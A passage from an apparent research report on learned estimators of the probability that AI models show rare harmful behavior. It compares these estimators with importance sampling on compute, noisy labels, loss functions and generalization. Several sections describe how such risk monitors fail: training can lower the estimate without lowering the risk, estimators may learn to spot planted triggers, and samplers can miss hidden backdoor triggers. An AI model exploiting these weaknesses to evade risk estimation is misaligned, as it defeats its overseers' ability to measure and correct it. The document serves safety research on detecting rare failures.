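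Amos notes that in many optimization problems, one can quickly check how good predicted solutions are and send the bad ones to a slower solver. A predicted probability of $10^{-9}$ has no quick check, since the obvious way to test it is to compute the answer directly. A developer could still check a random share of the estimator's answers. Checking half of them only doubles the break-even count in the worked example, to about 23,100. The developer could estimate the average error from these checks, but not identify which of the unchecked answers are wrong.

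### Who needs ten thousand answers

A one-off audit usually needs too few answers to justify training an estimator. An auditor who tests 200 behaviors in five deployment contexts needs 1,000 answers, and the table shows that computing them directly takes the least compute, even if each training label takes only a hundredth of the compute of a full-precision one. The objection that audits involve too few questions therefore holds for an auditor who would have to train the estimator from scratch. It is weaker if somebody has already trained one on earlier audits, since a new audit then needs compute only for queries, but that estimator has to work on a model it has never seen.

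Amortization is best suited to work where the same kind of question recurs. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, a 2024 review, gives the example of estimating carbon dioxide levels from spectra, where each new spectrum needs its own intensive calculation. The nearest equivalent in AI development is testing a model throughout its training. Asking the same 1,000 questions at each of 100 saved checkpoints requires 100,000 answers, almost nine times the break-even count with full-price labels.

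But direct answers may also take less compute when the questions are so similar, because the search on one checkpoint can start from a proposal distribution that worked on the previous one. Suppose this cuts the compute for both direct answers and labels by a factor of ten. The break-even count then rises from 11,500 to about 25,700, because training takes as much compute as before and each query saves less. With 100,000 answers, the estimator would still use less compute, but by a factor of about four instead of nearly nine. Anyone who argues for a learned estimator should compare it with a sampler that reuses its earlier work rather than one that starts from scratch each time.

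### Training a model to lower its own risk

Using risk estimates during training, as the Alignment Research Center plans to do, would require the most estimates. A training step on 1,000 inputs takes about as much compute as 3,000 forward passes, including the backward pass. Adding a direct estimate that takes 65,536 passes would multiply the compute for each step by about 23. Adding a query to a learned estimator that takes 100 passes, plus a backward pass through the estimator, would increase it by about 10 percent. Variational autoencoders are a precedent because their training queries the encoder at every step. Amos says that using the encoder shortens training from months to hours.

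Training also needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to lower the risk. Importance sampling can provide a gradient only for improving the model's behavior on the harmful inputs it finds, so it provides none if it finds no such inputs. This is why Wu and Hilton write that it "essentially recovers standard adversarial training", in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train on those.

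A learned estimator that takes the model's weights or activations as input can provide a gradient without any harmful input. An estimator that receives only a description of the behavior can't, because its input doesn't change when the weights do. The break-even count leaves out the benefit of having this gradient. Wu and Hilton have a similar reason for staying interested in methods that extrapolate from ordinary activations.

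However, a gradient can be wrong even when the estimate is nearly right. The labels give the probability for each case but don't directly show how it would change if the weights changed. Training can also find changes that lower the estimate without lowering the risk. Amos describes the same problem in robot control, where a network predicts how good each action is. Choosing actions purely to maximize that prediction is likely to turn up some that the network rates highly but that fail on the real system. The Alignment Research Center's plan therefore calls for an estimator that is robust to this kind of optimization, which is much harder to achieve than accuracy on ordinary cases.

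### Large models and models that change

An estimator that reads billions of weights can still use less compute per query than a direct answer, because the compute for a direct answer also grows with the size of the model. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 65,536 passes on 30-token inputs take about four million operations per weight. An estimator that spent 10,000 operations on every weight would use only as much compute per query as about 170 passes.

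The added computation matters more during training, because the estimator has to process every labeled case many times. If each query took 10,000 passes, that alone would raise the break-even count only from 11,500 to about 13,600 when every label takes the full computation. But going through 10,000 cases 33 times in training would take about $10^{10}$ passes, raising the break-even count to about 190,000. A developer can reduce this computation by making a compact summary of each model once and reusing it for every behavior and context.

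Models may also change before the estimator has saved as much compute as its training used. If training takes 10,000 directly computed labels and the estimator goes out of date after 5,000 answers, computing those answers directly would have taken less compute. But the developer can update the estimator instead of starting again. Suppose that after the initial training, for every 1,000 answers, the developer computes 100 new labels directly and uses a million passes to update the estimator. Each answer then takes about 7,700 passes, less than an eighth of the number needed to compute it directly. Updating on this schedule takes fewer passes than direct computation until nearly every case needs a new label.

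No one can say in advance whether 100 new labels would be enough to keep the estimator accurate. Amos lists cases that shift over time as an open problem for amortized methods, including shifts caused by another learning process that uses the predictions. Training a model to lower its own estimated risk causes this kind of shift, because it moves the model away from the cases the estimator learned from. Such training also has the greatest need for estimates that take little compute.

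## What a learned estimator can recover from noisy labels

A model trained on many importance sampling labels can be more accurate than the labels if their errors average out, even though a typical label is off by a factor of five or so. Whether the errors average out depends partly on the loss function, the formula used to score each prediction against its label during training.

### Why noise averages out and bias does not

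Write $\mu$ for the true probability of a case, $y$ for its label and $q$ for the learned estimator's prediction (here a single number, not a proposal distribution). The label differs from one run of the label generator to the next, and $\bar y$ is its average over many runs. Covert and colleagues analyze training with squared error, $(q-y)^2$. Their argument splits the error into two parts, $q-y=(q-\bar y)+(\bar y-y)$. Squaring and averaging over runs gives

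$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big]=(q-\bar y)^2+2(q-\bar y)\,\mathbb{E}[\bar y-y]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar y-y)^2\big].$$

The middle term is zero because $y$ equals $\bar y$ on average. The last term is the variance of the label, which does not depend on the prediction. Training can only reduce the first term, so the best prediction is $\bar y$. If the labels are unbiased, $\bar y=\mu$, and training on noisy labels has the same target as training on the truth.

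Biased labels give the estimator the wrong target. Let $E$ be the amount by which the average training loss exceeds the label variance, and let $B$ be the average squared bias. Covert and colleagues prove that the estimator's average squared error against the true values lies between $(\sqrt E-\sqrt B)^2$ and $(\sqrt E+\sqrt B)^2$. As training approaches the optimum, $E$ goes to zero and both bounds approach $B$, so more labels can't remove the bias.

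Noise slows learning. For a linear estimator that adjusts its weights a little after each label, Covert and colleagues show that the excess loss after $T$ labels is at most a constant divided by $T+1$, and that the constant grows with the label variance. They expect, but don't prove, that neural networks behave similarly, and they warn that very high noise can make training ineffective.

The argument also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh labels. A real training set is finite, often with one label per case, and a large network can memorize it. Its predictions then equal the noisy labels, so the noise isn't averaged out. Covert and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the network's error on separate noisy labels during training and keeping the version with the lowest error. This requires no true values, because noise raises the expected error of every version by the same amount.

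### How well it works in practice

In one experiment, the labels were Shapley values, which measure how much each of 196 patches of a photograph contributes to a classifier's answer. A standard method, KernelSHAP, estimates them by running the classifier many times with random patches blanked out. Covert and colleagues trained a network on labels from 512 runs per photograph for 9,469 training photographs. Its predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP estimates from 20,000 runs per photograph, about 40 times as many. The ratio is closer to 30 after counting the fifty passes of training, which take as much compute as another 183 runs per photograph. With the same total compute, the network was more accurate than KernelSHAP for datasets of 250 to about 10,000 photographs.

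Their experiments on scoring training examples show how much the number of examples matters. With 10,000 examples, a network trained on labels based on 50 samples each reached a correlation of 0.9 with near-exact values, but with 250 examples it improved little on its labels. On a set of 50,000 small images with five samples per label, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the near-exact values, compared with 0.58 for the labels.

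All these networks started from networks already trained to classify the same data, so they didn't have to learn the useful features from noisy labels. An estimator of rare failures may not have such a good starting point.

Covert and colleagues also tried SGD-Shapley, a biased label generator. Its labels often had the smallest squared error of the three generators they compared for Shapley values, but the network trained on them was less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures. So the most accurate sampler for single estimates is not necessarily the best source of training labels.

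This makes Wu and Hilton's ranking of samplers less useful for choosing a label generator, because they scored estimates only after applying the correction $ax^c+b$. Raising a noisy estimate to a power changes its average in a way that depends on the noise, so the corrected estimates can be biased even if the raw ones are unbiased. Training on the raw estimates is therefore safer.

Pratt and Feldman had a similar problem in their epidemic simulations. For the average number of infected people, they prove that when each label is estimated from $M$ outbreaks, the label noise adds only a term proportional to $1/M$ to the expected loss. For the covariance, they train on a kind of matrix square root, which guarantees that the predicted matrices are valid. But the square root of a noisy estimate is not, on average, the square root of the true value, so the network learns a biased target. Only more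 outbreaks per label can reduce that bias.

### A loss function for tiny probabilities

The true probability minimizes expected squared error, but errors on tiny probabilities barely affect the loss. Suppose two cases have true probabilities of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Predicting $10^{-7}$ for the rarer one is wrong by a factor of 100 but adds only about $10^{-14}$ to the loss. A ten percent error on the more common one adds $10^{-12}$, a hundred times as much.

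Covert and colleagues found that a network trained on noisy Banzhaf values had a lower squared error than its labels but was worse at ranking the patches within a photograph. Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values, are small for most photographs and large for a few. Rescaling every label to the same size improved the ranking, but it also biased the labels because the correct scale had to come from the noisy label itself.

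Training on the logarithms of the labels with squared error would penalize a tenfold error equally at every scale. But when labels are noisy, the average of their logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average, so the estimator would learn values that are too low. If unbiased labels follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of a factor of five, the estimator learns a value about 27 percent of the true probability, however many labels it has.

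Economists have the same difficulty when they forecast volatility, the variance of an asset's returns. Nobody observes the true variance, even afterwards, but if the average return is zero, the square of one day's return is an unbiased though very noisy estimate of it. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out which forecast is best under each of nine common loss functions when such estimates replace the true variance. For normally distributed returns, these forecasts ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it.

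Squared error and QLIKE, economists' name for a loss equivalent to the Itakura–Saito loss, both gave the right answer. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (Wang, An and Zhu, 2021) summarizes Patton's general result. Among losses that depend only on the difference between label and forecast, only squared error ranks forecasts correctly under any unbiased noise, and among losses that depend only on their ratio, only Itakura–Saito does. The ratio is the relevant measure for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude.

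To train with the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used only for scoring, put the label in place of the reference value:

$$\frac{y}{q}-\ln\frac{y}{q}-1=\frac{y}{q}+\ln q-(\ln y+1).$$

The part in parentheses depends only on the label, so dropping it doesn't change which prediction is best. It does matter for labels of zero, which make the full loss infinite but leave the shortened loss at $\ln q$. Averaged over runs of the label generator, the shortened loss is

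$$\frac{\bar y}{q}+\ln q,\qquad\text{with slope}\qquad\frac{q-\bar y}{q^2}.$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $\bar y$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at $q=\bar y$. Only the average label enters the calculation, so the result holds even if almost every label is zero.

Squared error and Itakura–Saito share this property because both are Bregman divergences, a family of losses built from convex functions. *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) gives the theorem that the average label is the unique best prediction for every loss in the family. The theorem requires the label-only term to have a finite average. Labels of zero violate that condition for Itakura–Saito, so the term must be removed before training.

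The same loss can compare two trained estimators on fresh noisy labels, since the noise adds equally to both expected scores. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) proves that the losses that keep such comparisons exactly robust to unbiased noise are the same ones that preserve the ranking of forecasts. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) argues, however, that QLIKE can favor forecasts that are too high, because it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. For estimates of dangerous behavior, overestimating may be the better error.

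### When most labels are zero

Suppose the true probability is $10^{-7}$, and one in a hundred runs of the label generator finds the behavior and returns $10^{-5}$, while the other 99 return zero. The labels are unbiased, but each is off by at least a factor of 100. The table shows the value an estimator would learn from an unlimited number of such labels.

| Training method | Value learned |
|---|---|
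| Shortened Itakura–Saito loss, $y/q+\ln q$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Squared error on logarithms, zeros replaced by $10^{-12}$ | $1.2\times10^{-12}$ |
| Squared error on logarithms, zeros replaced by $10^{-15}$ | $1.3\times10^{-15}$ |
| Squared error on logarithms, zeros dropped | $10^{-5}$ |
| Shortened Itakura–Saito loss, labels capped at $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ |

With logarithms, the number that replaces the zeros practically determines the answer. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) prove a related result about estimated treatment effects on outcomes that can be zero. If the treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, a researcher who uses a log-like transformation that accepts zeros can get an effect of any size by changing the outcome's units. In half of the published papers they replicated, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than 100 percent. *Dealing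 with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) found 48 articles that had to deal with zeros, of which 48 percent added a constant and 31 percent dropped the zeros.

Capping the largest labels is another common way to reduce noise. Wang and colleagues recommend it for small samples, where a few extreme values can reverse a comparison that would be correct with more data. They raise the cap as the data grow, so that the bias shrinks. With rare events, the few large labels account for the entire probability, so a cap set too low removes most of it.

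If a case has a single label and that label is zero, its shortened Itakura–Saito loss is $\ln q$, which falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero. A network that can distinguish the zero-labeled cases from the others can therefore keep lowering its training loss by predicting ever smaller probabilities for them. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin, 2019) studies the same loss in regression, under the name gamma pseudo-maximum likelihood. It derives the exact conditions under which no finite best fit exists, and these are easier to meet when many labels are zero. In the example, 99 labels in 100 are zero, so a flexible network would be at serious risk of this failure.

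One remedy is to set a minimum for the predictions, which is much less harmful than replacing zeros in the labels. A minimum of $10^{-12}$ still lets the estimator learn $10^{-7}$. The developer can also label each case several times and stop training when the score on separate labels gets worse. That score worsens sharply when a prediction is far too low, because a single label of $10^{-5}$ on a case with a prediction of $10^{-12}$ adds ten million to the loss.

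Another option is the Poisson loss, $q-y\ln q$. Its expected value is also smallest when $q$ is the average label, and it doesn't fall without limit when a label is zero. Correia and colleagues find that a finite best fit exists under much weaker conditions than with the gamma version. But the Poisson loss gives rarer behaviors less weight, so a tenfold error at $10^{-9}$ adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the expected loss as one at $10^{-5}$.

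Even with a suitable loss, each label in the example contains little information. Its standard deviation is about ten times the true probability, so the average of $N$ labels has a relative error of about $9.95/\sqrt N$. Reducing that error to ten percent takes about 9,900 labels, of which about 99 are nonzero. The estimator has to get that much information from labels on many different cases, and it can do so only if the cases share a pattern it can learn.

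### Many rough labels or fewer precise ones

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can label many cases roughly or fewer cases precisely. If the labels are unbiased and their compute is proportional to the number of samples, one argument for rough labels is that ten of them, each on a different case, can use the same compute as one precise label and give the estimator nine more cases to learn from.

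Pratt and Feldman tested this by dividing the same number of simulated outbreaks in different ways. With about $10^5$ outbreaks, the error for the mean ranged from 3.3 to 5.7 percent depending on the split, and the error for the covariance ranged from 7 to 32 percent. For both, the best split was in between the extremes. For a budget of $B$ outbreaks, they fitted these formulas to the best splits:

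| Quantity | Outbreaks per case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $0.21\,B^{0.42}$ | $4.86\,B^{0.58}$ |
| Covariance | $1.15\,B^{0.48}$ | $0.87\,B^{0.52}$ |

At $B=10^5$, this means about 3,900 cases with 26 outbreaks each for the mean, but about 350 cases with 290 outbreaks each for the covariance. The covariance needs more precise labels because extra outbreaks reduce the labels' bias as well as their noise. The exact exponents probably won't carry over to rare failures, where the labels are far noisier. But the difference between the two rows should matter for importance sampling, because labels from the independent-token method (ITGIS) are unbiased, like those for the mean, while labels from the random-walk method (MHIS) are biased, more like those for the covariance.

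Importance sampling also uses compute to find a good proposal before its samples are useful, so beyond some point, accepting rougher labels saves little. MHIS discards the first third of its model calls, so keeping only a hundredth as many samples would still take about a third of the full compute.

A hundredth of the ITGIS budget is 655 calls, fewer than three of its batches, so the proposal would still be close to the original distribution. At a true probability of $10^{-7}$, only about one in 15,000 labels made with this budget would contain a hit. Ten percent accuracy would take about 1.5 million of these labels, or a billion calls, as many as random sampling needs. If full-budget labels were unbiased with a typical error of a factor of five, about 1,200 of them, or 80 million calls, would be enough for the same accuracy.

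The earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that each label takes a hundredth of the compute, is therefore too optimistic for these two methods if every label requires its own search. It would be more realistic if many cases could share one proposal, as in Angell and colleagues' experiments.

### How much better than its labels an estimator can be

More labels can't help an estimator distinguish cases that have identical inputs. If half of such cases have a probability of $10^{-5}$ and half have $10^{-9}$, the best prediction under the Itakura–Saito loss is their average, about $5\times10^{-6}$. That is 5,000 times too high for the cases at $10^{-9}$, and a direct label could easily be closer.

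If the input contains the relevant information and an estimator with $k$ adjustable parameters can represent the true pattern, its typical relative error after $N$ labels is, by a standard approximation, about $\sqrt{kv/N}$, where $v$ is the variance of a label divided by the square of its true value. The labels in the zero-heavy example have $v=99$, and 10,000 of those labels would contain only about 100 hits. An estimator with 100 parameters would then have roughly one hit per parameter, and it would need nearly a million labels to reach ten percent relative error. A neural network has far more than 100 parameters, but training may restrict how freely it uses them, so its accuracy has to be measured on separate labels.

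The unbiased labels that are typically off by a factor of five have $v\approx12$. An estimator with 100 parameters trained on 10,000 of them would have a typical error of about 35 percent, much smaller than that of a single label.

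## Generalization to behaviors, distributions and models that were never sampled

An estimator that is accurate only on cases like its training cases saves little compute, because every new kind of case needs new labels. A new case can involve a different behavior, input distribution or model, or a probability lower than any in the training set. The table shows what each kind of new case requires.

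| What is new | What the estimator needs as input | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | A description of the behavior, such as the target token and its scores on ordinary inputs | Which features of a behavior make it more or less likely in this model |
| Input distribution | The prompt, a sample of inputs, or the model's activations on such a sample | How the probability changes when the inputs change |
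| Model | The model's weights, or its activations or outputs on a set of inputs | How a network's internals determine its rare behavior |
| Rarity | The same inputs as for more common cases | How the pattern continues below the lowest label |

Several of these often change together. If a developer trains an estimator on early checkpoints and uses it on a later, safer one, the model is new and its failures are probably rarer too.

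### Another behavior of the same model

The most direct evidence about new behaviors comes from Wu and Hilton's Gaussian baseline, which they call Gaussian Logit Difference. Its two inputs are the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the target token's logit minus the highest logit. This gap is zero when the target is on top and negative otherwise, so if it followed a bell curve, $m$ and $s$ would determine how often it reaches zero. The baseline's formula has roughly the shape of a bell curve's tail,

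$$\hat\mu=\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a\,m}{s+\epsilon}\right)^2+b\right)+c,$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ are the four fitted constants. Wu and Hilton scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens, so the scores measure generalization to new behaviors.

The baseline reduced the typical error only slightly, from a factor of about 13 to 11 for the one-layer model and from 14 to 12 for the four-layer model. It did worse than the best constant for two of the 24 pairs of model and distribution.

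One likely reason is that tiny probabilities are very sensitive to the shape of the tail. For a normal distribution, a probability of $10^{-9}$ means that zero lies six standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation were ten percent larger, the probability would be about 25 times as high. Two tokens can also have the same mean and standard deviation even though a rare combination of inputs pushes only one of them to the top.

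Most of the reference probabilities were accurate, so noisy labels are not the main explanation. The result shows that two summary numbers from ordinary runs contain little information about the tail, at least when combined in this way. Ordinary runs may still contain more, since Quadratic Logit Decomposition also uses only ordinary runs and had a lower average loss at all three model sizes. It uses the model's full final activations. A larger network that takes those activations as input might do even better, though it would need far more than the 256 tokens available for each fit.

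The experiment doesn't test the other kinds of generalization. Wu and Hilton fitted separate constants for each input distribution, and the tokens used for fitting covered the same range of probabilities as the tokens used for scoring.

### Another input distribution

A fixed prompt counts as an input distribution here because the model's output varies randomly between runs. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a model to predict how likely a reasoning model is to repeat its answer when rerun on the same prompt. They produced the labels by running OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, ten times per prompt. The predictor started as a copy of that model, and its input was the prompt and one complete run, including the reasoning.

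The trained predictor was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two general-purpose models that received the same text but no training on the task. It also used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. Within a family of related datasets, it worked on a held-out variant without further training. The tasks covered math problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. A predictor trained on two of these needed up to 600 more training steps, with new labels, to adapt to the third.

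Sampled labels can therefore train a fast estimator that works on new prompts, at least when they resemble the training prompts. But ten runs can't measure a probability far below one in ten, and rare behavior may vary less smoothly from prompt to prompt. Angell and colleagues found a rewording that raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer by a factor of about 300 million. An estimator that gives similar prompts similar probabilities would miss such a jump.

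### Another model

To predict the behavior of a new model, the estimator needs information about that model, such as its weights. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) tested the use of weights on image classifiers in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. They trained about 30,000 small networks on each of four datasets, varying the learning rate, the optimizer and other settings. All the networks had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights. For each dataset, they trained a predictor on half of the networks and tested it on the other half.

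The best predictor used only 56 numbers, which were the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and biases in each layer. It explained between 98.4 and 99.3 percent of the variation in test accuracy. However, the task was fairly easy, since the training settings alone explained 92 to 94 percent.

Unterthiner and colleagues also applied each predictor to networks trained on the other datasets. They measured how well it ranked the networks by accuracy using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, so the predictors put 80 to 90 percent of pairs of networks in the right order. But the predicted accuracies were often too high or too low overall, because some datasets are harder than others. On much larger networks with a different architecture, $\tau$ fell to between 0.28 and 0.59.

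An auditor can use a ranking to decide which models to examine first, but not to determine whether the riskiest model fails once in a million uses or once in a billion.

#### The symmetry problem

A network's weights are an awkward input because many sets of weights give the same function. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behavior. Each network in the 2020 experiment had three layers of 16 filters. The filters in each layer can be ordered in about $2\times10^{13}$ ways, so each network has about $10^{40}$ equivalent lists of weights. A predictor that reads the weights as a plain list has to learn that all of these lists describe the same network.

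The 56 summary numbers avoid this problem because reordering neurons within a layer doesn't change the layer's mean or percentiles. They also predicted accuracy better than the full list of weights did on all four datasets.

A more general solution is to design the predictor so that reordering the neurons cannot change its output. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) calls such designs the state of the art for simple fully connected networks. Extending them to many architectures at once is harder, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described this problem as largely unsolved in March 2026.

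*Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) has since made progress on this problem. Its software determines from a network's code which groups of weights must be reordered together, so a single predictor can take networks with many different architectures as input. Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 image-classifying transformers across 100 architectures and predicted each network's loss on 20 groups of classes, for clean, blurred and noisy images. For architectures outside the training set, the predictor ranked the networks with an average $\tau$ of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier method.

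The ranking was nearly as good for architectures larger than any in the training set, with a $\tau$ of 0.75. But the squared error of the predictions rose from 0.22 to 0.51. Part of that increase is due to a harder test set, since the error from always predicting the training average also rose, from 0.97 to 1.55. As in the 2020 experiment, rankings carried over to new networks better than numerical predictions did.

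The largest of these networks had about 9 million weights. Kozyra and Bronstein also ran training steps on networks with up to 355 million weights, but those weights were random, so the runs show only that the computation is feasible. All 1,200 trained networks belong to one family and learned from one dataset.

#### What test inputs can miss

Another way to avoid the symmetry problem is to run each network on a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and predict from its responses. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its outputs. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on both the outputs and the activations in every hidden layer. The predictor ranked image classifiers by accuracy with a $\tau$ of 0.94 to 0.97, and small transformers with a $\tau$ of 0.92.

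Accuracy is an average over many inputs, so a moderate number of probes can reveal a lot about it. A failure on one input in a billion barely affects the average, and one of Sarangi and colleagues' theorems shows why outputs on probes can miss it. For any finite set of probes, there are two different networks that give the same output on every probe, each with only three hidden neurons and the ReLU activation, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. The proof uses a network whose output is zero except for a narrow bump between two probes. If the bump covers a billionth of the inputs and counts as the target behavior, that behavior has probability $10^{-9}$, but the outputs on the probes don't reveal it.

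For these networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. With enough randomly chosen probes, any two networks that agree on all of them probably have a small root-mean-square difference. But two networks whose outputs differ by 1 on a billionth of inputs have a root-mean-square difference of only about $3\times10^{-5}$. It would take around a billion random probes to have a good chance of hitting one of those inputs, which is no better than random sampling.

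Networks with smooth activations have a stronger guarantee. If such a network has $q$ weights, its outputs on $2q+1$ probes are enough to determine its function exactly. For a model with a billion weights, that is about two billion probes. The theorem assumes exact outputs, but in practice a narrow bump might change the outputs on the probes by less than the rounding error.

Hidden activations can reveal more than outputs. In the ReLU example, the neurons that form the bump are also active on inputs to one side of the bump, where their effects on the output cancel. In a large model, however, the predictor would still have to work out which combinations of neurons matter. The weights determine the function completely, but predicting a rare failure from them is not necessarily easy.

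Training across models would also require many labeled models. Kozyra and Bronstein's main comparison used 516 networks for training, and measuring a network's average loss takes only thousands of forward passes. Measuring probabilities near $10^{-9}$ by random sampling, as Wu and Hilton did, would take about 2.2 trillion passes for 516 networks. Importance sampling with a budget of 65,536 calls would take 34 million passes for one behavior per network, but the labels would be much less accurate.

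### The amortization gap

Even with informative inputs and good labels, a learned estimator may be less accurate than a method that works on each case separately, because one set of weights has to serve every case. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, defined this loss as the amortization gap and measured it for the encoder of a variational autoencoder. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a distribution $q$ over hidden variables that could explain it. The score of that distribution, $S(q)$, can be at most $\log p(x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the image. Cremer and colleagues also optimized the distribution separately for each image to find $q^*$, the best one of the same type. The total shortfall is then the sum of two gaps:

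$$\text{amortization gap}=S(q^*)-S(q),\qquad\text{approximation gap}=\log p(x)-S(q^*).$$

The approximation gap remains even after separate optimization, because the permitted type of distribution is too simple. The table shows both gaps in nats for three image datasets. One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
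| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

These gaps are for training images, so they don't come from a failure to generalize. With a larger encoder, the amortization gap fell to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing. But in a separate test on clothing images, a larger encoder overfitted and did worse on held-out images than a more flexible type of distribution.

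An estimator of rare-event probabilities has no approximation gap in this sense, because it outputs a single number that can take any value. It can have an amortization gap, which adds to any error from the labels or from missing information in the inputs.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of loss in networks that make predictions from tabular data. Developers train these networks on huge numbers of artificial datasets so that the networks can handle a new dataset in one pass. The paper compared their predictions with those of a slow sampling method that works on each dataset separately. The predictions were very close overall, and a small share of inputs accounted for most of the difference.

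More training did not remove the remaining errors. As the number of training datasets grew beyond about 10,000, disagreement between independently trained copies of one network fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent of test predictions. Making the network six times as large reduced disagreement from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. Hülskamp and colleagues think the errors persist on inputs that are rare in training because those inputs contribute little to the training loss. Similarly, if an estimator of rare failures is trained mostly on ordinary models, it may be least accurate on the unusual models that an auditor most needs to identify.

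Disagreement between several independently trained estimators can be a sign that a case is unfamiliar, and it can be measured without labels. But agreement doesn't prove that the estimates are right, because the estimators may share an error. Averaging the estimates also helped consistently in experiments by Hülskamp and colleagues.

The errors can grow further on cases outside the training range. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which applies amortized inference to combining two datasets, warns that its approximation is valid only for the kinds of cases its training simulator can produce. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) tests its network on problems with more dimensions or more data than in training. The network took a tenth of a second or less per problem, and its answers were still useful, with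 an average error between 0.027 and 0.040. A standard sampler took 95 to 308 seconds but was about 3 to 11 times as accurate, with an error between 0.0025 and 0.012.

### A test by rarity

Developers can measure common failures by random sampling, so the most valuable form of generalization would be from those failures to much rarer ones. A direct test is to train an estimator only on cases with probabilities above $10^{-6}$ and score it on cases between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$. Training a second copy on the full range and scoring both on the same held-out cases would show how much the missing labels reduce accuracy.

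Labels above $10^{-6}$ are compatible with many different tails. Suppose a behavior occurs when a score passes a threshold, and the probability of passing is $10^{-3}$ at one threshold and $10^{-6}$ at a higher one. A bell curve and an exponential tail can both match these values exactly. But where the bell curve gives $10^{-9}$, the exponential tail gives about $6\times10^{-9}$, and where the bell curve gives $10^{-12}$, the exponential tail gives a probability 77 times as high. An estimator can extrapolate correctly only if its training cases or its design favor the right kind of tail.

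Wu and Hilton tuned their temperatures on tokens that were more common than the ones they tested, which is a small precedent for this kind of generalization. The methods still worked, although they thought that tuning on more and rarer tokens would probably have improved the methods moderately. But they carried over only one setting of a sampler that still searched for each rare token, which is much easier than predicting the token's probability without a search.

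The reference runs could supply the data for a proper test. The typical error of a reference value is 1.5 percent at $10^{-6}$ and about 15 percent at $10^{-8}$. Because the values near $10^{-9}$ are much less precise, the tester should report results separately for each factor of ten in probability.

Removing the lowest-probability cases from training would also bias the estimator. Suppose among cases with the same description, one in 100 has a probability of $10^{-5}$ and the other 99 have $10^{-9}$. Their average is about $10^{-7}$, but the training set would contain only the cases at $10^{-5}$, so the estimator would learn that value. A fairer version of the test would keep all the training cases and label them by random sampling with ten million runs. Cases well below $10^{-6}$ would then mostly be labeled zero, but the labels would still be unbiased estimates. A developer could also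 do this in practice, because it requires no reference values for training.

Under the Itakura–Saito loss, an estimator that fails to extrapolate can score much better if it errs upward than if it errs downward by the same factor. If the true probability is $10^{-8}$ and the estimator outputs its minimum of $10^{-6}$, its loss is 3.6, whereas an estimate 100 times too low would have a loss of 94. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss with an adjustable balance between the two kinds of error and an optional extra weight for rarer events. Their loss also stays finite when an estimate is zero, so zeros need no correction before scoring.

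Any such score requires the true probabilities of the test cases, or close approximations. Random sampling can provide these for small models and short inputs. But if each sample is a 1,000-token answer, a reference run of four billion samples generates over four trillion tokens for one model and one input distribution. Estimating probabilities near $10^{-12}$ would require a thousand times as many. If importance sampling estimates were the reference instead, the score would measure agreement with the sampler, even where the sampler misses failures.

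Testers can also get reference values from small networks with planted triggers, because they can calculate a trigger's exact probability however rare it is. However, an estimator might learn to recognize how the testers plant triggers, which would not help it with failures that arise in ordinary training. Accurate estimates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$ on small models would be evidence that extrapolation is possible, but a developer who relied on the estimator at $10^{-12}$ in a large model would be assuming that its accuracy extends to rarer events and larger models.

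## Blind spots that a learned estimator copies from its labels

Averaging over noisy labels and extrapolating to new cases both depend on the labels being right on average. Importance sampling labels can be unbiased in theory and still all miss the same part of the probability, as happened with the second trigger in the zebra network.

### Noise and blind spots

Suppose a model shows the target behavior with probability $10^{-6}$ through inputs that a search can find, and with another $10^{-6}$ through inputs that contain a hidden trigger. The true probability is then $2\times10^{-6}$. The proposal distribution makes the findable inputs common but produces the trigger only once in $10^{12}$ draws. With 65,536 draws per label, the budget in Wu and Hilton's experiment, the chance that a given label includes the trigger is

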